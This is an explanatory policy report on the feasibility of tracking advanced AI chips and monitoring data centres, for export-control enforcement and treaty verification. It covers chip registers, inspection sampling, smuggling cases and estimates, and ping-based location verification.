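# The feasibility of global GPU tracking and data-centre monitoring

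## What tracking and monitoring are meant to establish

GPU tracking means recording which advanced AI chips exist, who owns them and where they are after their makers have sold them. Data-centre monitoring means observing the sites that house those chips, from outside or inside, to learn how much computing they do and what kind. No worldwide system for either exists, but governments and researchers have proposed one for two purposes. The first is to enforce export controls. The United States restricts exports of its most powerful chips to China and some other countries, and smugglers can evade the restriction by moving chips there after the sale. The second is to verify compliance with a possible treaty. Some researchers expect that rival states may want to agree limits on AI development, and neither side would trust the other to comply without checks.

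### Chips, servers and data centres

An AI chip is a processor that carries out very many calculations at the same time. Most of the arithmetic in training a model (setting its internal numbers from data) and in inference (running the finished model for users) can be done in parallel, so an AI chip far outperforms the general-purpose processor in an ordinary computer at this work. The best known are graphics processing units, or GPUs, chiefly from the American company Nvidia. Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium do the same job with other designs. No natural line separates AI chips from lesser ones, so a monitoring body would have to choose a threshold and would not count the chips below it. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to a scenario of AI progress, set its threshold just below the A100, Nvidia's leading chip of 2021.

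Chips work in groups. An Nvidia server of the H100 generation typically holds eight, while the newer GB200 commonly comes in a rack of 72, whose high-speed links let them work almost as a single machine. Operators connect servers or racks into a cluster, which can train one model, and a data centre supplies one or more clusters with power and cooling. *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), from the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates that one of the largest sites, Amazon's Project Rainier campus in Indiana, had about 700,000 Trainium2 chips and over 600 megawatts of computing equipment at the end of 2025. A single H100 accounts for roughly 1.45 kilowatts, including its share of the server and network but excluding cooling and electrical losses.

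Code and data are harder to track than chips because a developer can copy a program in minutes, and the copy takes up no visible space. For this reason, *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, argues that states can place verifiable controls on compute (computing power and the chips that provide it) more easily than on data or algorithms. Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI chips needed over 10 gigawatts of power, about twice what New York City consumes, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). The chips are also expensive, and few firms can design them. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* attributes the large majority of global capacity to Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei.

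### Measuring computing power

Since chips differ so much in speed, a bare count of them means little. Epoch AI therefore converts each type into H100-equivalents. It takes the number of 8-bit operations that a chip can perform per second according to its specification and divides by the H100's figure, 1,979 trillion. (An 8-bit operation works on numbers that occupy eight binary digits; fewer digits mean less precision and more speed.)

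United States export rules use total processing performance, or TPP, which multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the length in bits of the numbers it operates on. For an H100, that gives 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. This makes speeds at different precisions comparable, because a chip that runs half as fast on numbers twice as long has the same TPP at both precisions.

In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that administers the export rules, restricted the supply of chips to data centres that give certain foreign companies remote access to more than a set amount of computing power. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million TPP in total. At 15,800 TPP each, that is about 760 H100s. Using Epoch AI's specifications,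 the threshold converts as follows for three common chips.

| Chip | H100-equivalents | TPP | Chips needed for 12 million TPP | Power of that equipment, without cooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1 | about 15,800 | about 760 | 1.1 megawatts |
| Nvidia GB200 | 2.53 | about 40,000 | about 300 | 0.6 megawatts |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 0.66 | about 10,400 | about 1,150 | 1.0 megawatt |

Four or five racks of GB200s would reach the limit while drawing about a thousandth of the power of the Indiana campus. Each more efficient generation of chips also lets an operator fit the same computing power into a smaller and cooler room.

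Both units measure a chip's theoretical peak speed and leave out how fast it can fetch data from memory, which often limits real performance. BIS accounts for this in some of its rules. Its January 2026 rule on sales to China, which provides for case-by-case review of licence applications for chips such as Nvidia's H200, sets a ceiling on memory bandwidth as well as a TPP ceiling of 21,000.

Outsiders can count in these units only roughly. OpenAI disclosed its power use, an estimated 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI spread that power over the mix of chips that Nvidia had been selling and arrived at 1.74 million H100-equivalents. A separate calculation, from the $16.3 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud computing that year, gave 1.64 million. For the end of 2024 the two methods agreed less well, at 384,000 and 506,000. Even the better estimate for 2025 has a 90% interval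 from 1.25 to 2.19 million, so it could miss several hundred thousand chips. The power-based method also relied on OpenAI publishing its power use, which a government hiding chips would not do.

### Four questions

A monitoring system may have to establish where each chip is, which data centres exist, what those data centres compute, and who uses them. A good answer to one of these questions usually does not answer the others.

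A chip can be exactly where its owner declared it and still serve a customer the law was meant to exclude. In the mid-2020s Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the most advanced American chips but could apparently rent time on them in other countries, as The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) recounts, and data centres were built in South-East Asia to serve them. Even perfect location data would not have revealed this practice, which the November rule addresses.

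Knowing who owns a chip does not reliably show who uses it. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of the chips they use from cloud companies. Anthropic rents some of its capacity from Google, whose laboratory, Google DeepMind, is a competitor. An inspector also cannot determine a customer's nationality by examining a machine. In May 2026, BIS (2026) told exporters to keep seeking licences for advanced chips meant for companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or in a country under a United States arms embargo, such as China. Checking a company's headquarters and ultimate parent requires company records, and sometimes a lengthy investigation of shell companies.

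Knowing that a data centre exists does not show what it is being used for. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) treats an unauthorised data centre and an unauthorised training run as separate violations. A satellite may find the building, and inspectors can roughly estimate how many operations its chips perform by measuring the electricity it draws. But the same number of operations could train a new model or answer the public's questions with an old one, and a treaty might forbid the first and permit the second.

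Inspectors could confirm every calculation at every declared data centre and still learn nothing about undeclared ones. A hidden site need not be large. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that groups of perhaps 5,000 chips each, in separate places, may be able to carry out a large training run together. This is one reason they favour tracking chips from the factory onwards instead of relying on a search for secret buildings. The supply chain is narrow, and a complete list of chips and their locations would lead inspectors to the buildings that house them. But a country that makes its own chips could keep some off the list, and the list would not lead inspectors to buildings that held only unlisted chips.

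The questions build on one another. To show that no one is conducting a forbidden training run, Scher and Thiergart would first locate the chips, then rule out sites with too little computing power to matter, then check what the remaining sites are running. In the last step, the inspected state accounts for its chip-hours (one chip running for one hour) and shows that the hours it cannot account for are too few for a violation. This calculation leaves out any chips missed in the original count, so even good checks at the declared sites cannot make up for an incomplete count.

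### Two purposes

Export controls are rules set by a single government. The United States has legal power over the exporter and usually over the chip's designer, and it can investigate by any means its law allows. It needs evidence good enough to refuse a licence or bring a prosecution, but China does not have to accept it. A check that makes smuggling slower and more expensive does some good even if a fair number of chips get through.

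Tracking must meet a higher standard if it is to verify an agreement between rivals. Scher and Thiergart suggest reading their report as an answer to how the United States and China could each verify the other's compliance with a treaty on AI development. The likely cheat would then be a state with its own engineers and intelligence services, which could keep the chips for as long as it liked. For example, a chip might prove its location by answering signals from distant servers and signing each answer with a private key, a secret number stored inside it. Anyone who extracted the key could send signed answers from somewhere else. A major power might well have a laboratory that can extract the key, even if a smuggler does not.

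Harack and colleagues call the state that demonstrates its compliance the Prover and the state that examines the evidence the Verifier. Under many agreements, each side would be both. Whatever the Prover opens up to show compliance may also expose military or commercial secrets. Harack and colleagues call this the transparency-security trade-off and consider it the central political difficulty for some agreements. Suppose an American company built a reporting device into its chips and an American server collected the reports. The Commerce Department might accept that, but the Chinese government would have reason to suspect that the device could leak secrets or shut the chips down. American officials would likewise have little trust in a device that China had built alone. Each side would need to examine the equipment's hardware and code, and then be sure that nobody had swapped the equipment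 afterwards.

The purposes also affect each other. Scher and Thiergart concede that an agreement may be unnecessary, at least for a time, if export controls and strong security against model theft preserve the American lead. Export controls also concentrate chips in fewer countries, so a later agreement would have to include fewer governments.

How much states could verify today depends heavily on what they would let inspectors see. Harack and colleagues judge that states cannot now verify rules about the computations in data centres, but could after five years of serious effort. Their assumptions are deliberately pessimistic, including that militaries and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work and that a treaty may have to cover that work. Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about the near term, since physical access can often substitute for technology that does not exist yet.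 Inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras at once if the host let them in. Both works expect that verifying what the chips compute, which is harder, will take years of development.

### What counts as feasible

Claiming that monitoring is feasible means little without specifying how much hidden computing power a method would detect, how soon, with what confidence, at what cost and with whose consent. Wasil and colleagues address part of this by asking for warning that is "early", meaning before the violator has gained a meaningful advantage, and "reliable", meaning that a violation would very probably be detected.

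How early monitoring must detect a training run depends on how many chips the run uses. Wasil and colleagues say the most powerful models of 2024 took about 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train. If H100s sustain 40% of their peak 8-bit speed, a reasonable assumption for a well-run cluster, 760 of them would need a little over six months for a run of that size, 5,000 about a month, and 100,000 a day and a half. Newer models take more computing, though better algorithms reduce the amount needed to reach an old result. A yearly inspection could arrive after a run on any of these clusters had finished.

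A small percentage of the world's AI chips can still be a large amount of computing power. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* estimates that 16 million H100-equivalents were operating worldwide at the end of 2025. Even a register that covered 99% of them would miss 160,000, which is within Epoch AI's estimated range for Anthropic's total at the end of 2024. Monitoring must also produce few false alarms, because people will soon stop acting on warnings from inspectors who keep accusing innocent sites.

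Besides the expense of equipment and salaries, monitoring can take up computing time and expose secrets. Epoch AI assumes that Anthropic paid about $2 an hour per H100-equivalent in 2024. At that price, a check that stops 100,000 H100-equivalents for an hour costs about $200,000.

Wasil and colleagues sort their ten methods by whose consent each requires. A state can use satellites, customs records and informants without the consent of the state it suspects. Wasil and colleagues caution, however, that coarse methods such as estimating energy use may reveal only large violations. Inspections need the host state's permission, while location tracking and reporting by the chips themselves need the manufacturers' cooperation. The US government can impose conditions on Nvidia without China's agreement, but inspectors can enter a data centre in China only while the Chinese government allows it.

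## Registering chips and checking the count

A chip register records each chip's identity, owner and declared location, and is updated at every transfer. No complete register exists, though chip designers, server makers and data-centre operators already hold most of the information it would need. Scher and Thiergart divide the work into two stages. The monitoring body first locates the chips at a starting date, either by inspecting what owners declare or by watching the plants that make new ones. It then monitors them continuously, using cameras in the data centre or a secure mechanism on the chip, so that it does not have to search for them again. Either stage can fail if chips are diverted on the way to their declared site, as hundreds of thousands probably were in 2024 and 2025.

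### From the factory to the data centre

Chips are easiest to count when they are made, because very few plants make advanced AI chips. TSMC, a Taiwanese contract manufacturer, makes and packages most of Nvidia's, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*. Packaging joins the bare processor to its memory and mounts both in a unit that fits on a circuit board. Some processors on every silicon wafer are defective, so counting packages that pass their tests would be more accurate than counting wafers. Testing can involve several trips between plants, and the register would have to record each one. For example, Vietnam has chip-testing facilities, so testing is a plausible reason for a shipment there from Taiwan even when the chips are really going somewhere else.

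Each chip then needs an identity that nobody can move to another object, which rules out relying on a serial number on a sticker. Nvidia's recent data-centre chips also contain a private key, fixed during manufacture, that they can use to sign messages. This allows attestation, in which a chip proves its identity and the state of its software cryptographically. The register would list each serial number with the matching public key, which anyone could use to check the chip's signature but not to forge it.

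After that, every company that handles the chip makes an entry. The server maker reports which chips it has put in which server, each seller reports the buyer, and the data-centre operator reports the building and rack. Inspectors compare a random sample of entries with the machines in the data centre. When a chip breaks or becomes too old to be worth the electricity it uses, the owner proves that it has destroyed the chip or reports who bought it. Without this step, an owner could claim that any missing chip had been scrapped.

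| Step | Entry in the register | Who has the information today |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication and packaging | Number of working chips | The plant and the chip designer |
| Identity | Serial number and public key | The chip designer |
| Assembly | Which chips are in which server | The server maker |
| Transfer | New owner and address | Buyer and seller; customs offices see part of it at borders |
| Installation | Building and rack | The operator and, for some customers, Nvidia |
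| Inspection | Result for each chip in the sample | Nvidia, server makers and BIS, each for the sites it has visited |
| Retirement | Proof of destruction, or the buyer's name | The last owner, if anyone |

The chain is weakest between the server maker and the data centre. Chip designers often do not sell to the final user, as a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) explains in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026). A chip may go through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller, and each sale is an opportunity for diversion, the movement of a chip to an unauthorised place or user. Each seller knows its own customer but often has only that customer's word about who buys the chip next. Customs offices generally record goods by category and value, so their records cannot show where a particular chip went.

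*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposes that the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) use its existing powers to require notice of every export, re-export and change of ownership of a controlled chip. A dishonest reseller could still file a false notice, or none. But investigators could then use the register to identify the last owner to have accepted the chip, and hold that owner responsible if it was missing.

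Even a count taken at the factory doesn't establish who really ordered the chips. CNAS noted in 2025 that TSMC was under investigation for its role in making chips for Huawei, the Chinese technology company.

The governments of countries that import chips may know less than the sellers about who buys them. In March 2025 Malaysia's trade minister said the United States had asked his country to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips, Fortune (2025) reported. In late 2026 a later minister was still urging Nvidia to disclose which companies buy its GPUs. By then Bloomberg had found servers with Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the GB200, in a Shanghai data centre. *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers* reports that Gigabyte, which made the servers, confirmed it had originally shipped them to a customer in Malaysia but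 did not name the customer.

Nvidia has the beginnings of its own register. In July 2026 it reportedly shortened its list of authorised customers in Asia after sending out field inspectors (Morales 2026, *Nvidia slashes list of authorized customers in Asia*). Telepolis.pl's *NVIDIA mówi dość. Gigant zaczyna walkę z przemytem* reports that Nvidia cut the list by more than half, and that its staff checked contracts and interviewed end users to weed out shell companies. That autumn, American officials nevertheless reportedly pointed to gaps in the company's checks (Dent 2026, *NVIDIA's Smuggling Problem Is Getting Worse*).

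On 30 November Nvidia went further and said it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States to use its free Fleet Intelligence tool (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). Neoclouds are cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. Customers use the tool to verify the identity and location of their hardware, and BIS can use the results in an audit. When Nvidia made the announcement, the tool covered more than 100,000 GPUs. If all were GB200s, they would equal about 250,000 H100s, less than 2% of the 16 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI counted worldwide at the end of 2025. China would be unlikely to accept the records under a treaty because an American company holds them.

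### How many chips inspectors must check

Inspectors do not have to look at every chip. Suppose an operator has declared 10,000 chips and 5% of them are missing. Each random check then has a 95% chance of finding the chip in place. The chance that 59 checks all find their chips is 0.95 multiplied by itself 59 times, or about 4.8%, so 59 checks give slightly more than a 95% chance of finding at least one gap. Smaller gaps need larger samples:

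| Chips missing from 10,000 | Random checks for a 95% chance of finding at least one gap |
|---|---|
| 500 (5%) | 59 |
| 100 (1%) | about 300 |
| 10 (0.1%) | about 2,600 |
| 1 (0.01%) | 9,500 |

As long as the sample is a small part of the stock, the number of checks needed is roughly three divided by the share of chips missing, and hardly depends on the size of the stock. Inspectors need about 300 checks to detect that 1% of chips are missing, whether the stock is 10,000 chips or a million. But 1% of a million is 10,000 chips, twice the size of the groups that Scher and Thiergart think might jointly carry out a secret training run. To detect a gap of 5,000 chips in a million, inspectors would need about 600 checks. A clean result shows only that a gap above the chosen size is unlikely, so some chips could still be missing.

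Shortcuts in choosing which chips to check can ruin the sample. For example, an inspector might save time by opening eight H100 servers and checking all 64 chips inside. But smugglers tend to take whole servers, so once the inspector has found one chip in a server, the other seven add almost no information. If 5% of the servers are gone, checking eight gives only a 34% chance of detecting that any are missing.

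Discrepancies can also have innocent causes, such as operators sending faulty chips back for repair or clerks mistyping serial numbers. If one entry in 200 is wrong for such reasons, a sample of 300 has a 78% chance of including at least one discrepancy, even at a site that has diverted nothing. Inspectors therefore cannot treat every discrepancy as a violation. They need prompt repair and retirement records to explain the innocent ones, and a usual error rate to compare with the rest.

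Checking a sample costs little in lost computing time. If 300 checks each stop an eight-chip server for an hour, the loss at $2 per chip-hour is $4,800. Staff and travel would normally cost far more, especially for chips spread over many countries. Tavenner reports that physical inspections were no better value than remote timing checks in any scenario CSET modelled.

These calculations hold only if inspectors choose the chips at random from the register. If the operator chooses the sample, it can present 59 chips that are still there, and a site that has lost half its stock will pass. Long notice also weakens the check, because an operator with several sites could move chips to the one that inspectors are about to visit. Checking the sites on the same day, or keeping cameras at the exits, would make that harder.

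Inspectors must also be able to tell a declared chip from an object with the same label. They can do this by giving the chip a fresh random number to sign and checking the signature against the public key in the register. The machine should have no outside connection during the test, or a chip somewhere else might supply the signature. If a state can extract private keys, inspectors would also need to examine the chips physically.

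### Dummy servers in the Super Micro case

A criminal case in New York shows what can happen when checks rely on labels. In March 2026 prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of the American server maker Super Micro, and two other men with conspiring to divert servers to China. According to the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, the defendants directed a company in South-East Asia to buy about $2.5 billion worth of servers between 2024 and 2025, and false documents named it as the end user. A logistics firm then allegedly repacked the servers in unmarked boxes and sent many of them on to China, including at least $510 million worth within a few weeks in the spring of 2025.

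Super Micro's compliance team audited the buyer in August 2025. According to the indictment, the conspirators had filled the storage sites with thousands of dummy servers, which were non-working replicas. They later prepared some of the dummies for an inspection by the Commerce Department. One defendant, Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, and a broker allegedly used a hair dryer to remove serial-number stickers and fix them to the dummies and their boxes. Surveillance cameras recorded them doing it.

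A larger sample would not have helped an inspector who compared stickers with a list, because every box could have carried a correct number. Any dummy would have failed a cryptographic check, because it had no chip to sign the reply. The footage also supports the case for the cameras that Scher and Thiergart would install at declared sites, though prosecutors used it as evidence after the servers had gone.

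*Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to break export controls. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and the third man, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, had not appeared in court by then. Super Micro is not a defendant and has said its current senior leaders did not know of the scheme.

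An honest inspection can also miss smuggling because of when it takes place. Journalists described a $120 million order for servers with 2,400 chips that was large enough to trigger a mandatory visit from Nvidia's staff to check that the customer had installed the equipment properly. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) still includes those chips in its table of smuggling cases. A visit at installation shows, at best, that a chip was present that day, but it does not establish that the customer was lawful or that the chip will stay.

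### How many chips go missing

Other prosecutions involve smaller quantities and simpler methods. The first conviction for smuggling AI technology came from Operation Gatekeeper, an investigation in Texas. Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025, according to the US Department of Justice. Click2Houston's *Sugar Land man pleads guilty to smuggling AI computer chips to China* (2025) values the chips at over $160 million and describes a network of shell companies and falsified shipping papers. In another case, the US Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged* alleges that three people sought chips from a Californian hardware company to ship to China through Thailand. Constantin also reports that in October 2026 prosecutors charged a Californian with sending $300 million worth of AI servers to China.

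Cases like these cover only the smuggling that investigators have found and alleged. Researchers have to guess at the rest. CNAS produced an influential estimate for 2024 using Monte Carlo simulations, which draw a random value for each uncertain quantity many thousands of times and collect the results. It modelled two routes. In one, shell companies bought modest numbers of chips from resellers and re-exported them. In the other, smugglers set up working cloud companies as fronts, bought large quantities directly from server builders or chip makers, and sent on a portion. The median estimate was 140,000 chips smuggled that year, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

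CNAS also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for export-controlled chips. The sellers' claimed stock implied a total of around 100,000 H100s. CNAS calls these data patchy and probably unreliable, and sellers have reasons to exaggerate, but an open market like this would be hard to explain if only a few thousand chips had reached China despite the controls.

Epoch AI extended the work to the end of 2025 and estimated the total in two ways. Its diversion estimate starts with indictments and press investigations of chips that left lawful supply chains. The allegations add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI discounts this for false or exaggerated claims and then scales it up for undetected smuggling, for a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents. Its resale estimate multiplies the number of vendors in China's grey market, perhaps 38 to 150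 in 2024, by the number of chips each sells in a year, and adds an allowance for buyers who bypass the market. The median is 700,000. The combined estimate has a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. That median is about 3% of the world's AI computing power and a third of China's.

The interval is wide mostly because the detection rate is uncertain. If investigators and journalists find 80% of smuggling, the true total is 1.25 times the known one, but if they find 10%, it is ten times the known one. No one has measured the rate for chips. Epoch AI allows for both possibilities, with a median of 25% influenced by detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

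The Super Micro allegations and those about Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, account for nearly nine-tenths of the known total. The Megaspeed case is the closest thing to a public test of a register. Bloomberg reported that the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, while Nvidia had catalogued the equivalent of some 86,000 across Megaspeed's sites. This leaves about 50,000 GPUs, or 37% of the imports, without a known location. If inspectors had drawn seven serial numbers at random from a full list of the imports, they would have had a 96% chance of picking at least one missing chip. This gap does not prove that the missing chips went to China, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none did.

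The published estimates partly depend on one another, so their agreement is weaker support than it looks. ChinaTalk, a publication on Chinese technology and policy, put the total through 2025 at 452,000 H100-equivalents, well inside Epoch AI's range. But ChinaTalk started from CNAS's figure for 2024, and Epoch AI's resale model uses CNAS's assumptions about vendors. An error in those assumptions would affect all three estimates.

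Trade records also provide evidence of possible smuggling. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling worth about $3 billion would produce that gap. But some of the gap may have an innocent cause, since countries often record imports by where the goods were made and exports by where they go next, so a server that travels through a third country can appear in one country's records of the trade and not the other's.

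C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit networks, looked for individual transactions. In Chinese government records from July 2025 to January 2026, it found universities and research institutes buying at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million, as part of much larger contracts. In trade data from 2023 to 2025, it found 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China. At the price the universities paid, those shipments would amount to fewer than 500 chips. C4ADS counted only chips that a document mentioned explicitly and says its findings almost certainly understate the flow, so the study is better evidence of the routes than of the quantity.

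C4ADS also traced Megaspeed's owners but could not establish who ultimately controls the company, and says only that the owners may have ties to China. Nvidia, in its own count, found most of the GPUs at Megaspeed's sites. Tom's Hardware, however, in its account of the C4ADS study, describes all $4.6 billion of Megaspeed's Nvidia imports as having gone to China.

The smugglers in these records mostly used old methods of concealment, including shell companies, false end-user statements, and relabelled boxes, some of which went through customs as tea or toys. Smuggling is profitable enough to justify some effort. CNAS estimated that smugglers probably made about $140 million in profit from just three reported cases, at a time when BIS had about $55 million a year to enforce export controls.

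American authorities have also placed tracking devices in selected shipments of Dell and Super Micro servers with Nvidia and AMD chips, according to an August 2025 Reuters report summarised in *US Reportedly Hid Trackers in Shipments to Monitor AI Chips* (Crouse, 2025). Most of the devices were in the packaging, and some were inside the servers. At least one instance dated from 2024, and the aim was to build cases against people the authorities already suspected. BIS, the FBI and Homeland Security Investigations declined to comment. A tracker shows where a box or server goes, but someone may unpack the chips and move them elsewhere. Tracking also depends on secrecy, so it suits an investigation better than a register that every owner knows about.

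### Chips that a new register would miss

A register that records chips as they leave the factory would miss those already in use. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. If that continued and the world's total stock grew at the same rate, chips made before the register began would make up 40% of the stock after one year, 16% after two and 6% after three. But their number would fall only as they wore out, and the 16 million H100-equivalents that existed in late 2025 could do as much forbidden training in 2028 as when they were new.

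The monitoring body would therefore have to register the old stock too. It could ask owners to declare their chips, compare the declarations with the sales records of chip designers and server makers, and trace any serial numbers that nobody had declared. Ownership is concentrated enough to make much of this manageable. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held an estimated 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. The remaining 29% would be about 4.6 million H100-equivalents, held by many smaller companies, universities and governments. If an owner said it had scrapped a chip years ago but had no record of doing so, inspectors would have no way to tell whether that was true.

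Smuggled chips are the part of the old stock that owners are least likely to declare to an American agency. Owners might be more willing to declare them to their own government under a treaty because, as Epoch AI notes, selling export-controlled chips is not illegal within China. An accurate Chinese declaration would have to include smuggled chips, and the serial numbers would help American investigators trace their suppliers. Negotiators might have to offer some form of amnesty to get a complete list.

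Chips from other designers and plants need separate arrangements. In the third quarter of 2026, a register of Nvidia's products alone would have missed about 800,000 of Google's TPUs, equivalent to 2 million H100s. TPUs should be among the easier chips to add, since Google keeps many of them in its own data centres and they change hands less often. Chips that Chinese companies make in China are much harder to add. American law gives BIS no access to the plants, and the Chinese government has no reason to share its records to help enforce export controls aimed at China.

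ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* (2026) shows how uncertain the count is from outside. It estimates that Chinese users have about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, including chips they rent in other countries, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. The evidence is much better for some parts of this total than for others. Lawful purchases from foreign companies, at just over 460,000, are the best documented because the sellers are public companies that publish accounts. ChinaTalk estimates that smuggled chips add another 452,000. Domestic production and rented computing power together account for the remaining total of roughly 1.9 million, which ChinaTalk considers the bulk of China's compute. A register that covered Malaysia and other countries where Chinese users rent chips could include those chips, but it would still miss chips from Chinese plants.

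A second ChinaTalk analyst worked backwards from the computing power that China's AI models would need for training and daily use, and also arrived at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. The two analysts compared notes only after finishing. Their agreement is encouraging, but ChinaTalk claims confidence only to within an order of magnitude and says that a tight range is unknowable. Counting in H100-equivalents may also understate China's capacity to serve models to users. China lawfully bought about 1.5 million of Nvidia's deliberately slowed H20 chips, which count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents, but an H20 may serve models better than an H100 because of its high memory bandwidth.

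Chinese production is still small compared with Nvidia's. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and that the figure could fall to about 1% by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory chips. A register used for export controls could probably omit that many chips and still be useful, but a government planning to cheat on a treaty would choose the chips that no foreign company had recorded. To include them, inspectors would need to count finished packages at Chinese plants, as they would in Taiwan, and check the totals against memory supplies. Scher and Thiergart suggest also using staff interviews and whistleblower programmes to check what a country says about its chip production. They list supply-chain tracking among the measures that governments must begin early, since every month of unobserved production adds chips that inspectors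 will later have to find by other means.

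## Verifying a chip's location by signal timing

A register lists where each chip should be, and an inspection can confirm that it was there on one day, but the owner could move it between inspections. Location verification is meant to let a regulator check a chip's location repeatedly from a distance. The leading proposal, ping-based location verification (PLV), measures how long a signal takes to reach the chip and return. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply means the chip must be near the sender.

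### From reply time to distance

PLV relies on landmark servers, which are trusted computers at known places. A landmark sends the chip a challenge, a fresh random number that the chip signs with its private key. The landmark checks the signature against the register, as an inspector would on site, and times the reply on its own clock.

The challenge must be new each time, or a smuggler could record the chip's old answers and replay them from a computer beside the landmark. The signature prevents that computer from producing a valid answer itself. Falsifying the time the chip reports would not help the smuggler, because the test uses only the landmark's clock.

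The measured interval, called the round-trip time, covers the journey in both directions. It therefore limits how far away the chip can be:

distance ≤ signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light travels about 300 km per millisecond in a vacuum and about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre. If a landmark in Kuala Lumpur receives a correct signature 4 milliseconds after sending the challenge, the signal had 2 milliseconds to travel each way, so the chip is within 600 km, or within 400 km if the signal travelled through fibre. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is about 1,900 km away, so the chip is not in China. Any reply within 12 milliseconds would also have ruled out China.

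*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 study from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, discusses calculating a chip's maximum distance from either the speed of light or the slower speed of signals in fibre. The fibre speed gives a smaller circle of possible locations, but a radio or satellite link might be faster. No signal can travel faster than light, so if a smuggler set up a relay in Kuala Lumpur to forward each challenge to a chip in Shenzhen, some 2,500 km away, the relay would have to wait at least 17 milliseconds for the signature.

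One landmark can only place the chip within a circle, and the circle of 600 km radius around Kuala Lumpur includes Singapore. A second landmark could be in Penang, about 600 km from Singapore. If it receives its reply in 3 milliseconds, the chip is within 450 km of Penang and so cannot be in Singapore. With more landmarks, the chip must lie where all the circles overlap.

A later technical outline, also called *Location Verification for AI Chips*, adds practical steps. Each landmark pings the chip about 20 times and keeps the fastest reply, since congestion can only add time. The system repeats the check over hours or days and flags a chip only if suspicious readings persist. Studies the outline cites achieved accuracy of around 100 km with 80 landmarks in Europe and 450 in the United States.

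Accuracy depends heavily on how close the landmarks are. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) tests location checks on rented GPUs. It located a B200 to within 79 km in a region with many landmarks, and an older V100, whose nearest honest landmark was farther away, to within 298 km.

This precision is more than enough to tell whether a chip is in Malaysia or China, but it is not enough at some borders. Gdańsk in Poland is about 100 km from Kaliningrad in Russia, so a landmark beside a chip in Gdańsk would need to receive its reply within about 0.67 milliseconds to show that the chip is not in Kaliningrad. IAPS thinks several landmarks would probably be enough for each of North America, South America, Africa, Australia and Western Europe. In East Asia, Eastern Europe and parts of South-East Asia, a single landmark might cover only one large city or subregion,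 because China or Russia is much closer.

### Why a slow reply proves nothing

Internet traffic rarely takes the shortest path. In an example from IAPS, data sent from Moscow to New York, about 7,500 km in a straight line, may pass through Stockholm and Munich and travel 11,050 km. Routers along the way also hold data in queues. Signal timing alone can't distinguish these delays from a greater distance to the chip, so every delay enlarges the area where the chip might be. The table shows the effect for the landmark in Kuala Lumpur.

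| Round-trip time | Greatest distance at light speed | Greatest distance in fibre | Does it rule out Hainan, 1,900 km away? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 milliseconds | 600 km | 400 km | Yes |
| 8 milliseconds | 1,200 km | 800 km | Yes |
| 15 milliseconds | 2,250 km | 1,500 km | Only if the signal went through fibre |
| 40 milliseconds | 6,000 km | 4,000 km | No |

All four replies could come from the same chip in the same Malaysian building, with its connection varying from day to day. The 40-millisecond reply could also come from Shenzhen. According to IAPS, the average round trip between Seoul and Shanghai takes about 356 milliseconds, slightly longer than the 349 milliseconds between Seoul and Bratislava, even though Bratislava is about nine times as far from Seoul as Shanghai is.

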